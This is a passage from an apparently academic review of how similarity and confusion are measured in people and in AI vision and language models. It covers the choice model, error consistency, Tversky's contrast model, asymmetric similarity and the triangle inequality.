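The formula also assumes that all items are equally similar to themselves. Corter notes that this seems not to hold in Rothkopf's data, where people who heard the same Morse signal twice answered "same" more often for some signals than for others. If the self-similarities differ, the formula gives s_ij² / (s_ii s_jj), which makes pairs of hard-to-recognise signals look too similar. Confusions in the Morse and letter data are also asymmetric, which Nosofsky attributed largely to bias. Finally, the formula is unreliable with small samples. If nobody happens to call A "B" in 50 trials, it gives a similarity of zero, however often people call B "A".

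### Confusability and rated similarity

*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) points out that researchers often use rated similarity as a stand-in for the probability of confusing two things. The two usually go together, but they can diverge for several reasons.

Confusions are informative only about things that are hard to tell apart. In good light, hardly anyone mistakes a banana for an orange or a bicycle, so both error rates are close to zero, but people rate the banana as far more like the orange. In poor light, someone may mistake a lemon for a tennis ball and still rate the lemon as more like an orange than like a tennis ball, because they know what lemons are. Confusions mostly measure what people can still perceive despite noise, dim light or a short exposure, while people can also use their knowledge when rating similarity. Noise that hides colour will produce different errors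 from noise that hides outlines, even though people's concepts have not changed.

The set of possible answers also affects confusions. Corter found this when testing a proposal by the psychologist Carol Krumhansl that items with many close neighbours seem less alike, perhaps because people make finer distinctions among them. Corter had 51 students rate the similarity of ellipses. All of them saw the same nine, and each also saw three near-copies of one of two target ellipses. The near-copies did not lower the similarity ratings of the ellipse they surrounded. Corter also found no effect of crowding in two more rating experiments and two discrimination experiments. But when people identified letters from a set of six, crowding did change their answers.

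The choice model can explain this without any change in similarity. In the unbiased example above, people call A "B" 20% of the time. Suppose we add a third item, C, with a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.25 to B. When shown A, people now sometimes answer "C" instead of "A" or "B", so they call A "B" only 12% of the time. The formula still gives a similarity of 0.25 for A and B, because the rate of correct answers falls in the same proportion. But someone who reads similarity directly off the error rates will conclude that A and B have become less alike.

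A model that matches people's ratings may therefore fail to match their confusions, and the reverse. Neither result can stand in for the other.

### Comparing the confusions of people and models

Labeling a set of pictures is enough to produce an image classifier's confusion matrix, but it is much harder to get one from people. Many classifiers use 1,000 categories, which allows 999,000 kinds of error, and few people could keep that many categories in mind. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes a common solution, which is to merge the categories into 16 broad ones such as dog, car and chair. That leaves 240 kinds of error, and researchers can then measure how far the distribution of people's errors is from the distribution of a model's.

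People and good classifiers make few errors on clear photographs, so most cells of their confusion matrices are close to zero and the matrices can look almost the same. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), for example, human observers and the classifier VGG-16 both labelled colour photographs, and most cells of their matrices did not differ significantly. Distorted images are a better test because they produce more errors to compare.

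*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared neural networks with people, using about 83,000 human answers to pictures with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, low contrast and rotation. For each pair of categories, it measured how often each was mistaken for the other. The two rates differed in 71% of pairs for people, by an average of 4 percentage points, and in 54% of pairs for the networks, by an average of 14 points. The networks' errors tended to be concentrated in a few answers.

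The 71% needs some caution because it counts differences of any size, and a table with more answers will contain more small differences. The size of the differences is better evidence. Each observer's average difference was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while ordinary networks ranged from 12.1 to 15.4. Training on distorted images brought some networks down to 2.5 or 3 points, but their share of pairs with any difference stayed well below the human figure.

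A favourite wrong answer is what a strong response bias would produce, so the networks might have human-like similarities and unusual biases. But the networks' favourite changed with the kind of distortion, and it changed more for them than for people. Perhaps noise of a certain kind really does make every picture look like a bottle to a network. Caglar and colleagues describe each matrix with an equation of much the same form as the choice model:

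P(j | i) ∝ p(j) · exp(−λρ_ij)

The overall frequency of answer j, p(j), replaces the bias term, and exp(−λρ_ij) replaces the similarity term. But unlike s_ij, ρ_ij may differ from ρ_ji, so the equation can treat a one-way error as part of the similarity structure. Fitting the ordinary choice model to the same tables would help show how much of the difference between people and networks is due to response bias.

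Caglar and colleagues also tested the common practice of averaging a matrix with its mirror image. They estimated from each matrix how steadily errors increase as a system keeps less information about the picture. Averaging made the estimated increase less steady in about 90% of matrices, and it changed the classifier ResNet-152's results more than people's. Averaging can therefore distort comparisons between people and models as well as lose information.

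### Errors on the same images

Two systems can have identical confusion matrices and still make their errors on entirely different pictures. Suppose a person and a model each see the same 20 photographs of cats and call four of them dogs. The cat rows of their matrices are the same, but the person may have missed four cats whose outlines were hidden behind a fence, while the model missed four hairless cats because it relies on fur.

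Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that detects this, called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two systems are both right or both wrong, c_obs. Two accurate systems will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, that is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

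The score is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 1 if the systems always fail on the same images and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the cat example, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the person and the model missed the same four cats, κ is 1. If two of the four were the same, c_obs is 0.8 and κ is 0.375. If they missed no cats in common, c_obs is 0.6 and κ is −0.25.

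Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 standard image classifiers and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. One test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Error consistency between people averaged 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and the classifier ResNet-50, 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, and 0.711 between the two networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

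However, the low scores partly reflect differences in accuracy. The correct answer for these pictures is the shape. If a person names the shape 80% of the time and a network that relies on texture names it 20% of the time, they can agree on at most 40% of the pictures, and κ cannot exceed 0.12. A preference for texture is a real difference from people, but κ then adds little to what the accuracies already show. In a test with black silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%, which allows a κ of up to 0.56.

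Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one system copies some of its answers from another equally accurate system and gives the rest independently, κ is the share it copies. When accuracies differ, κ also reflects the mismatch. If one system is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does, so a model that always answered correctly would score 0 even if its concepts were fully human.

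Klein and colleagues also found that κ is very noisy. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in an influential benchmark of 52 models. When they recalculated the benchmark's results from many random resamples of its data, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. A slightly higher κ is therefore weak evidence that one model's errors are more human-like than another's. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system, with an accuracy of around 75%.

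### What recent models get wrong

In the same benchmark, OpenCLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, had an error consistency of 0.28 with people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, raised it to 0.37 by blurring the input images, without retraining the model.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
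| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

Shrinking OpenCLIP's pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, as Imagen does with its input, was enough to make OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's. This weakens other researchers' suggestion that Imagen made human-like errors because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues suggest that shrinking helps because people in the benchmark saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision loses fine detail at such short exposures. The blur that produced the most human-like errors roughly matched this loss.

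This result makes it harder to infer strategies from errors. The blur did not change OpenCLIP's learned weights, so whatever concepts it has did not become more human. Much of its earlier disagreement with people came from details that it could detect and they could not. A low κ may therefore reflect a difference in visual acuity, and a high κ may be partly due to the choice of blur.

Error consistency also doesn't depend on which wrong answer a system gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the images they both get wrong, again corrected for chance.

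*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used both measures and grouped the distorted pictures by how hard people found them. Under mild distortion, several models gave wrong answers similar to people's, but people still agreed more with each other than with the models about which pictures were hard. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks and vision transformers swapped rank between mild and severe distortion, which an average over all the pictures would hide. With only four people per condition, small differences are uncertain here too.

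A good error consistency score does not guarantee human-like confusions. Caglar and colleagues found that even the models the benchmark ranks as most human-like on this measure still concentrated their errors on fewer pairs of categories than people did. In matrices pooled over levels of distortion, the rate of mistaking the first category for the second differed from the rate of the reverse mistake in 50% of pairs for the models, compared with 92% for people.

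Newer models answer questions about images instead of just naming objects. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on 960 questions with two possible answers each. With two options, systems that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so κ loses no information by ignoring which wrong answer each gave. People answered the same questions under four conditions, seeing the picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and reading the question either before or after the picture. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the hardest condition to 81% in the easiest. Thirteen models beat people in the hardest condition, but only six did in the easiest.

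The highest κ between any model and the human majority answer was about 0.4. In the easiest condition, the κ between one participant and the majority of the others averaged 0.63. Each majority came from only four to nine people, so the figures for individual models are rough. Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer after a brief glimpse, such as an 80-millisecond one. The instruction changed between 9% and 60% of each model's answers, but did not bring them closer to the answers of people who had been given only a glimpse.

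Many of the disagreements had little to do with concepts. Of the questions that the stronger models got right and the human majority got wrong, 76% came from three benchmarks that made up only 30% of the test. These benchmarks often ask about small details in large pictures, which people may have been unable to make out on the screen. More accurate models also leave fewer errors to compare, and the most accurate, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 93.5% of the time. Kang and colleagues take the overlap to show that people and models miss similar questions, not that they share a mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same list.

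## Checking for asymmetric similarity

A response bias can make confusions asymmetric even when similarity is the same in both directions. Amos Tversky argued that similarity itself is often asymmetric. People say that a son resembles his father, or that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. He claimed that their judgments of how similar one thing is to another follow the same pattern. If he was right, no distance can fully represent these judgments, because the distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a. The usual ways of comparing a model's vectors have the same limitation.

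### The contrast model

Tversky treated each object as a set of features. For objects a and b with feature sets A and B, he defined the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, which depends on factors like intensity, familiarity and how often people come across it. The weights θ, α and β are never negative and can change with the task. Tversky called this the contrast model and proved that it follows from five assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity. One is that two objects become more similar when they gain a shared feature or lose a distinctive one.

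In the question "How similar is a to b?", a is the subject and b is the referent. Swapping them leaves the shared features alone, so subtracting one similarity from the other gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) · [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

Tversky assumed that people focus on the subject, which makes α larger than β. In that case, S(a, b) is greater than S(b, a) exactly when b's distinctive features are more prominent than a's. If f is a sum over features, this means b is more prominent overall.

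Suppose North Korea and China share 10 features, North Korea has 2 of its own, China has 8, and every feature counts equally. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

S(North Korea, China) = 10 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.8

S(China, North Korea) = 10 − 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.2

North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because China's many distinctive features count for more when China is the subject. The asymmetry should vanish if the two countries are equally prominent. It should also vanish if someone asks how similar the countries are to each other, because neither is then the subject and α should equal β.

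### Countries, letters and Morse code

Tversky and Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, meaning better known or more powerful, such as the USA and Mexico. They first asked 69 students to choose between "A is similar to B" and "B is similar to A" for each pair. For every pair, most students chose the phrase with the less prominent country as the subject. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse.

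Two further groups of 77 students then rated the same pairs from 1 to 20, with the countries in each pair shown to one group in the reverse order. Ratings were higher when the more prominent country was the referent, but only by 0.42 points on average. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea 13.1. For a few pairs the difference was reversed. For example, the students rated Japan as slightly more similar to the Philippines than the Philippines to Japan. The overall effect was statistically significant, but much weaker than the near-unanimous choice of phrases might suggest.

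Ratings of 16 pairs of geometric figures showed the same tendency. Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested whether it also holds for confusions. They flashed two block letters in succession to 32 people, who said whether the letters were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed the same for ten trials, and people knew in advance which it was. Some letters contain others, as E contains F, and Tversky took the containing letter to be the more prominent. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard was the containing letter and 12.4% when it was the contained one. A habit of answering "E" cannot explain this difference, because people only judged whether the letters were the same and never had to name one.

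Tversky also looked at 555 pairs of signals of different lengths in Rothkopf's Morse code data. People said "same" more often when the shorter signal came first in 336 pairs, and when the longer one did in 181. The rest were ties. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, rising to 4.7 for pairs in which one signal contained the other. In a 1967 study by Wish that used patterns of three tones, the same comparison gave 241 pairs to 117. Despite their size, these samples support the contrast model less directly than the letters do, because neither study had a standard. Tversky could not tell beforehand which signal people would treat as the subject, and inferred from the asymmetry itself that it was the first one.

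The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found similar asymmetries involving "reference points", her term for the best examples of a category, such as a pure red, a vertical line or a multiple of ten. When she asked people to fill in the sentence "__ is virtually __", they usually put the reference point second, as in "103 is virtually 100". She also fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and had people place another at whatever distance felt right. They placed the second item closer when the reference point was at the centre.

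Rosch thought reference points have a special role in thinking. The contrast model requires only a difference in prominence, so it also predicts asymmetries between two poor examples of a category if one is more prominent. A small study by Johannesson gives some reason to doubt that reference points fully explain the asymmetries. Eight people rated the similarity of nine colours running from magenta through pure red to orange, with each pair in both orders. Johannesson estimated each colour's prominence from the asymmetries in these ratings. If reference points caused the asymmetries, pure red should have been the most prominent, with prominence declining on either side, but the estimates did not follow this pattern.

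### Keeping the space symmetric

Other psychologists accepted the asymmetries but thought that they could keep the idea of a mental space. Carol Krumhansl proposed adding the local density of items to the distance. In Corter's version of her formula, the dissimilarity of a and b is

d′(a, b) = d(a, b) + α D(a) + β D(b)

where d is an ordinary symmetric distance and D(a) measures how crowded the region around a is. Swapping a and b changes d′ by (α − β) · [D(a) − D(b)], so density has taken over the role of prominence. China would be less similar to North Korea than the reverse if China had more close neighbours in people's minds.

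Krumhansl found some support in the Morse data, where signals with asymmetric confusions also differed in density. But signals in dense regions also differ from others in how typical they are, among other things. Appelman and Mayzner reanalysed studies of letter identification and found asymmetries related to density, but in the opposite direction from what her formula predicts. The best evidence comes from Corter's experiments, where density did not affect similarity ratings, so it is unlikely to explain why ratings are asymmetric.

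Robert Nosofsky suggested in 1991 that many asymmetries come from properties of single items. Johannesson gives the general model he used, which Holman had introduced in 1979:

p(i, j) = F[ s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j) ]

Here p(i, j) is the observed similarity of i to j, s(i, j) is symmetric, r(i) and c(j) are biases belonging to each item, and F is any increasing function. The choice model for confusions works in much the same way. If f adds up over features, the contrast model also has this form, because we can rewrite it as

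S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one object. In the earlier example, North Korea has 12 features in all and China has 18, so the similarity of North Korea to China is 2 × 10 − 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 18 = 6.8, as before.

Tversky and Nosofsky disagree more about what counts as similarity than about the data. Tversky treats China's prominence as part of its similarity to North Korea, while Nosofsky treats that prominence as a bias added to a similarity that is the same in both directions.

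Nosofsky's account implies that the items have a fixed ranking, which determines the direction of every asymmetry. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a. A reliable cycle of asymmetries, such as one where c is instead more similar to a than a is to c, would contradict both this account and the additive version of the contrast model.

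Item bias may not explain asymmetries in comparisons between relations. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) had about 1,000 people rate how similar the relation between two words was to the relation between two others. Order made a significant difference in 77 of the 500 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. The rating was 4.76 out of 7 when people saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 when they saw "exhausted : run" first. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. Someone who starts with "angry : smile" may think of a mood and something people in that mood would rather not do, which also fits exhaustion and running. Someone who starts with "exhausted : run" may instead think of running as the cause of exhaustion, but smiling does not cause anger. On this explanation,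 the asymmetry depends on how the two pairs fit together rather than on how prominent each one is. However, a single asymmetric comparison cannot rule out item bias, because suitable values of r and c can always reproduce it.

### When people show the asymmetry

In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend Tversky's findings but had trouble reproducing them. In their first experiment, 84 American students rated the similarity of 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals from 1 to 9. When the students rated only these pairs, the average for countries was 5.48 with the more prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject, and the average for animals was 4.88 both ways. Adding pairs of tools, toys and drinks made no difference, and neither did specifying what to compare, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

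A second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk, and 261 students. Some of the students also listed the features that came to mind as they rated each pair. When judging similarity, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent (an average of 57.1 versus 51.1 per pair), as Tversky's assumption about focus predicts. But the ratings still showed no consistent asymmetry. Prominence was also harder to determine than in Israel. Students who chose the more prominent item of each pair often disagreed with students who chose the more natural phrase.

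An asymmetry appeared only when Aguilar and Medin selected the 12 pairs with the clearest difference in prominence and asked each person about both directions consecutively. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. Ratings differed as predicted in 9 of the 12 pairs, about the same proportion as in Tversky's study (15 of 21). Asking both questions together makes the direction obvious, but it may also suggest that the answers should differ. Aguilar and Medin then repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone and colleagues that had found small asymmetries between familiar and unfamiliar countries. They used the same countries and procedure but found no reliable effect.

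Familiarity can still produce an asymmetry when the features stay the same. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002), people rated pairs of colour patches before and after an unrelated task in which some colours appeared ten times more often than others. Their ratings became significantly more asymmetric. This supports the idea that frequency contributes to prominence. It also complicates comparisons with AI models, because a model's training data contains different things, in different proportions, from what the people in an experiment have encountered. The model could therefore represent the same features as people do and still have different asymmetries.

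Ratings are therefore an unreliable way to detect asymmetry. People have strong preferences about which item to name first, but these preferences affect their ratings only weakly, and only under some conditions. A model that gives the same rating in both orders may be behaving much like Aguilar and Medin's students.

### What a symmetric score leaves out

Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. Before comparing cosines with human ratings, researchers usually average the ratings for the two directions, which removes any information about asymmetry.

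To see what is lost, let m_ij be people's rating of the similarity of item i to item j. We can split every rating into two parts:

m_ij = (m_ij + m_ji)/2 + (m_ij − m_ji)/2

The first part is symmetric, meaning that it is the same for both orders. The second is antisymmetric, which means that reversing the order changes only its sign. Here are made-up ratings for three countries:

| Comparison | Rating | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part |
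|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea to China | 6.8 | 5 | +1.8 |
| China to North Korea | 3.2 | 5 | −1.8 |
| Japan to China | 5.0 | 4 | +1.0 |
| China to Japan | 3.0 | 4 | −1.0 |
| North Korea to Japan | 2.8 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Japan to North Korea | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 |

A model with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three pairs correlates perfectly with the averaged ratings. The correlation would still be perfect if every asymmetry were reversed, so that people rated China as more similar to North Korea than North Korea to China. A perfect match to averaged data therefore gives no evidence about the direction of the asymmetries. If we keep the six ratings separate, the model's correlation with them falls to 0.70, and no symmetric measure can do better.

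Keeping the directions separate is rarely enough, because real asymmetries are much smaller than these. In Tversky and Gati's country ratings, the antisymmetric part makes up only about 1% of the variance, so a model with no asymmetry could still correlate with the ratings at above 0.99. To learn anything about direction, researchers have to compare the antisymmetric parts on their own. The THINGS choices can't be used for this, because picking the odd one out of three objects involves no subject or referent.

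Cosine similarity is symmetric by definition, so its symmetry doesn't show whether a model's answers will be symmetric. A model can compute asymmetric relations internally. In the attention layers of a language model, for example, every token has a query vector and a key vector. The score linking token a to token b is the dot product of a's query and b's key, and the score in the other direction uses b's query and a's key, so the two can differ.

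### Direction in word vectors

One way to obtain a direction from vectors is to turn them into conditional probabilities. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, compared such probabilities with word associations, in which people see a cue word and answer with whatever word comes to mind. "Leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than "tiger" makes them think of "leopard". If P(b | a) is the share of people who answer b to the cue a, the asymmetry of the pair is

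log P(b | a) − log P(a | b)

A conditional probability resembles a version of Tversky's theory in which similarity is a ratio. When all the weight is on the subject, a, the similarity of a to b is f(A ∩ B)/f(A), the share of a's features that b also has. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 10/12 = 0.83, while that of China to North Korea is 10/18 = 0.56.

For older systems such as word2vec, which give every word one fixed vector, Zhang and colleagues calculated P(b | a) in two steps:

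1. Project b's vector onto a's: proj(b | a) = (b · a)/‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.
2. Divide by the total for all the words x that might come to mind: P(b | a) = exp(proj(b | a)) / Σₓ exp(proj(x | a)).

The dot product b · a is symmetric, but neither step is. Suppose all vectors have the same length, so the projection of "circle" onto "ellipse" equals that of "ellipse" onto "circle", and let both be 3. The only other words, "ring" and "ball", each have a projection of 3 onto "circle" and 1 onto "ellipse". Excluding the cue, P(circle | ellipse) = e³/(e³ + e + e) = 0.79, and P(ellipse | circle) = e³/(e³ + e³ + e³) = 0.33. "Ellipse" calls up "circle" more strongly than the reverse because "circle" has other close neighbours that compete with "ellipse". The asymmetry arises even though the space is symmetric, as it does in Krumhansl's and Nosofsky's accounts.

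This method does not work for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, because BERT gives a word a different vector in every sentence. Zhang and colleagues instead took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words, hid one of them and recorded the probability BERT gave to the hidden word. They report that BERT matched the direction of human associations well, even though it matched human similarity ratings more erratically than the older vectors did. The human data are also an imprecise target, because asymmetries from three large association datasets correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.68 for the most common kind of word pair.

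Word frequency complicates the result. If two conditional probabilities come from the same joint distribution, Bayes' rule gives

P(b | a) / P(a | b) = P(b) / P(a)

so the asymmetry is simply a matter of which word is more common. The calculation for BERT builds in a similar effect. It averages over all paragraphs that contain the cue and counts those without the other word as zero. If "circle" occurs in ten times as many paragraphs as "ellipse", the ratio gets a factor of ten in favour of "circle" before BERT's predictions come into it. Human associations favour common words too, perhaps just because these are easier to think of. Frequency is also one of the things that make an item prominent in Tversky's theory, so it would be wrong to dismiss its influence as an error. But a match in direction is better evidence of shared features if it remains after a comparison with word frequency alone.

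Another approach is to build the asymmetry into the network. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) presents a version of the contrast model that a network can learn by ordinary training. Objects and features are vectors, and an object has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is positive. The network learns the features along with θ, α and β. Replacing the last layer of an image classifier with a layer based on this model raised its accuracy on bird species from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trained, accuracy rose only 0.1 points, from 83.6% to 83.7%. These results show that a network can use an asymmetric measure without losing accuracy, but not that its asymmetries resemble people's. Nothing in the design requires α to be larger than β.

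### Asking language models in both directions

Researchers can give Tversky's test directly to a language model that answers questions. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the 21 country pairs to eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures, for a total of 96 combinations. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

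Uprety and colleagues set two criteria. When each prompt contained a single question, ratings had to be significantly higher with the less prominent country first. When a prompt contained both directions, the two ratings had to not differ significantly. They report that 9 of the 96 combinations met both criteria, though they list only 8. These include GPT-4 at one temperature with the wording closest to Tversky's, and the smaller Llama 3 at two temperatures with a different wording. Uprety and colleagues conclude that both models are aligned with human judgments on this task, but also note that the models mostly showed no significant asymmetry.

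Chance could account for much of this. The first criterion used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which would yield about five positive results in 96 if no model had any asymmetry. If the tests were independent, nine or more positive results would occur about 5% of the time, and eight or more about 11%. But the tests reused the same countries and the same few models, so they were not independent, which makes a cluster of false positives more likely.

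The wording of the questions is another reason for doubt. Three of the eight listed results came from the prompt "how similar are A and B?", which has no subject or referent, so under the contrast model people should show no asymmetry. Only five of the 64 combinations with a directional question met the criteria, and chance would produce about three. A human-sized effect would probably have shown up more often, because Tversky's students produced a t statistic of 2.92 across the same 21 pairs, well above the 1.72 that a one-sided test requires.

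The second criterion is also questionable. Uprety and colleagues assumed that people who see both directions together would give the same rating twice, but Aguilar and Medin found that their participants' ratings differed only when they saw both directions together. A model could therefore have failed the test because it behaved like those participants.

Memorisation is a problem mainly for the positive results. The country pairs have been in print since the 1970s, and North Korea and China are the standard example of asymmetric similarity. A model may have learned from its training text that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, and could repeat this without giving extra weight to China's features. Memorisation cannot explain why most combinations showed no effect, and if the models had learned the published result, they seldom applied it.

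GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current models. A new test should use unfamiliar pairs, with prominence ratings from people who do not take part in the main experiment. It should present each direction to the model in a separate conversation and include the non-directional question as a control. It also needs new human ratings of the same pairs under the same conditions, because otherwise a model could fail for not matching an asymmetry that people no longer show.

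## Checking the triangle inequality

Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean. In 1977, Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia had almost nothing in common. Tversky, writing that year, based this example on one by the psychologist William James and used it to cast doubt on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from a to c cannot exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

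### Why ratings alone cannot refute it

Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, of Cuba and Russia as 3, and of Jamaica and Russia as 9. Since 2 + 3 is less than 9, these ratings seem to break the rule. But a rating scale has no natural zero, so a rating of 2 could stand for a distance of 2, 6 or 102. If we add a constant k to every rating, the left side of the inequality grows by 2k and the right side by only k:

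(2 + k) + (3 + k) ≥ 9 + k whenever k ≥ 4

With k = 4, the distances are 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality holds. For any finite set of ratings, some constant makes the inequality hold. Asymmetry is easier to establish because it only requires one rating to be reliably higher than another, and adding a constant to both doesn't change which is higher.

Corter points out that the constant may have to be implausibly large compared with the ratings. A large constant makes all the distances nearly equal. With k = 100, for example, they are 102, 103 and 109. Tversky noted that the extreme case, where every pair of different items is at a distance of 1, satisfies all the metric axioms. The triangle inequality can therefore be tested only if we also assume something about how judgments relate to distances.

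### Plants that differ in two ways

In *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, Tversky and Gati (1982) added the assumption of segmental additivity. This means that if b lies between a and c on a straight line, the distance from a to c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

Made-up ratings of house plants illustrate how this solves the problem of the constant. The plants have short, medium or tall pots, and short, medium or long leaves. People rate the dissimilarity of two plants as 3 if they differ by one step in pot height and as 5 if they differ by two. Additivity then requires

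(3 + k) + (3 + k) = 5 + k

so k must be −1, and the distances are 2 for one step and 4 for two. Let the same numbers hold for leaves. Now compare a plant that has a short pot and short leaves with one that has a tall pot and long leaves. A third plant, with a tall pot and short leaves, is at a distance of 4 from each. By the triangle inequality, the first two are at most 8 apart, so people should rate their dissimilarity as 9 or less. If they rate it as 11, no constant can satisfy both assumptions.

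Tversky and Gati found violations of this kind with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. The objects had separable attributes, which people can easily consider one at a time. Objects that differed on both attributes were more dissimilar than the two assumptions allow. The result held for ratings of similarity and dissimilarity, and also for classification, inference and recognition errors, so it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. Tversky and Gati's explanation was that an exact match on one attribute, such as two plants having identical pots, makes objects seem especially alike. Objects that match on neither attribute lose this advantage.

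Their conclusion was that the triangle inequality and segmental additivity cannot both hold for separable attributes, and a defender of distances can give up additivity instead. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, did this using Shepard's law, by which similarity s declines exponentially with distance. They represented each item by its similarity to all the others. In a space of this kind, the distance between two items is

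D = √(2 − 2s)

which satisfies the triangle inequality but never exceeds √2. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on Shepard's map, D is 1.12 for one step and only 1.32 for two, far from the 2.25 that additivity would require. So the plants and faces rule out the usual geometric maps, in which distances along a line add up, but not every possible distance.

### A version for similarities

Most studies collect similarities rather than dissimilarities. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law in a more direct way to work out what the triangle inequality implies for them. If s = exp(−d), then d = −ln s, and the inequality becomes

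−ln s(A, B) − ln s(B, C) ≥ −ln s(A, C)

Multiplying by −1 reverses the inequality, and taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

s(A, C) ≥ s(A, B) · s(B, C)

The product is the lowest similarity that A and C can have. Suppose someone rates Jamaica and Cuba as 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, Cuba and Russia as 7, and Jamaica and Russia as 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The product is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which is more than 0.25, so the ratings violate the triangle inequality. As distances, the two short sides are 0.29 each and the long side is 1.39.

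The constant is still a problem, because adding a constant to the distances is the same as multiplying the similarities by a fraction. If the top of the scale means a similarity of 0.4 instead of 1, the three similarities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The product of the first two is 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so the rule holds. Yearsley and colleagues assume that a rating of 9 means a similarity of 1. But their participants only rated pairs of different things, so under this assumption a rating of 9 puts two different things at a distance of zero.

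The result also depends on the exponential form of the law. Some psychologists have used s = exp(−d²) instead, mainly for people with long training in identifying easily confused items. With this form, the lower limit in the example falls from 0.56 to 0.32, so ratings of 7, 7 and 3 still break the rule, but 7, 7 and 4 no longer do.

### Do people break the rule?

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online. About half rated the similarity of every pair within 19 triplets of countries, and the rest did the same for 21 triplets of other things. In each triplet of items A, B and C, they expected A and C to be less similar to each other than either was to B. They excluded people who used very little of the scale or almost only its ends, which left 191 participants for countries and 197 for the other triplets. For each triplet, they counted how many participants gave ratings that broke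 the triangle inequality, and compared this with 25%, the share of all possible combinations of three ratings that break it.

| A | B | C | Participants who broke the rule |
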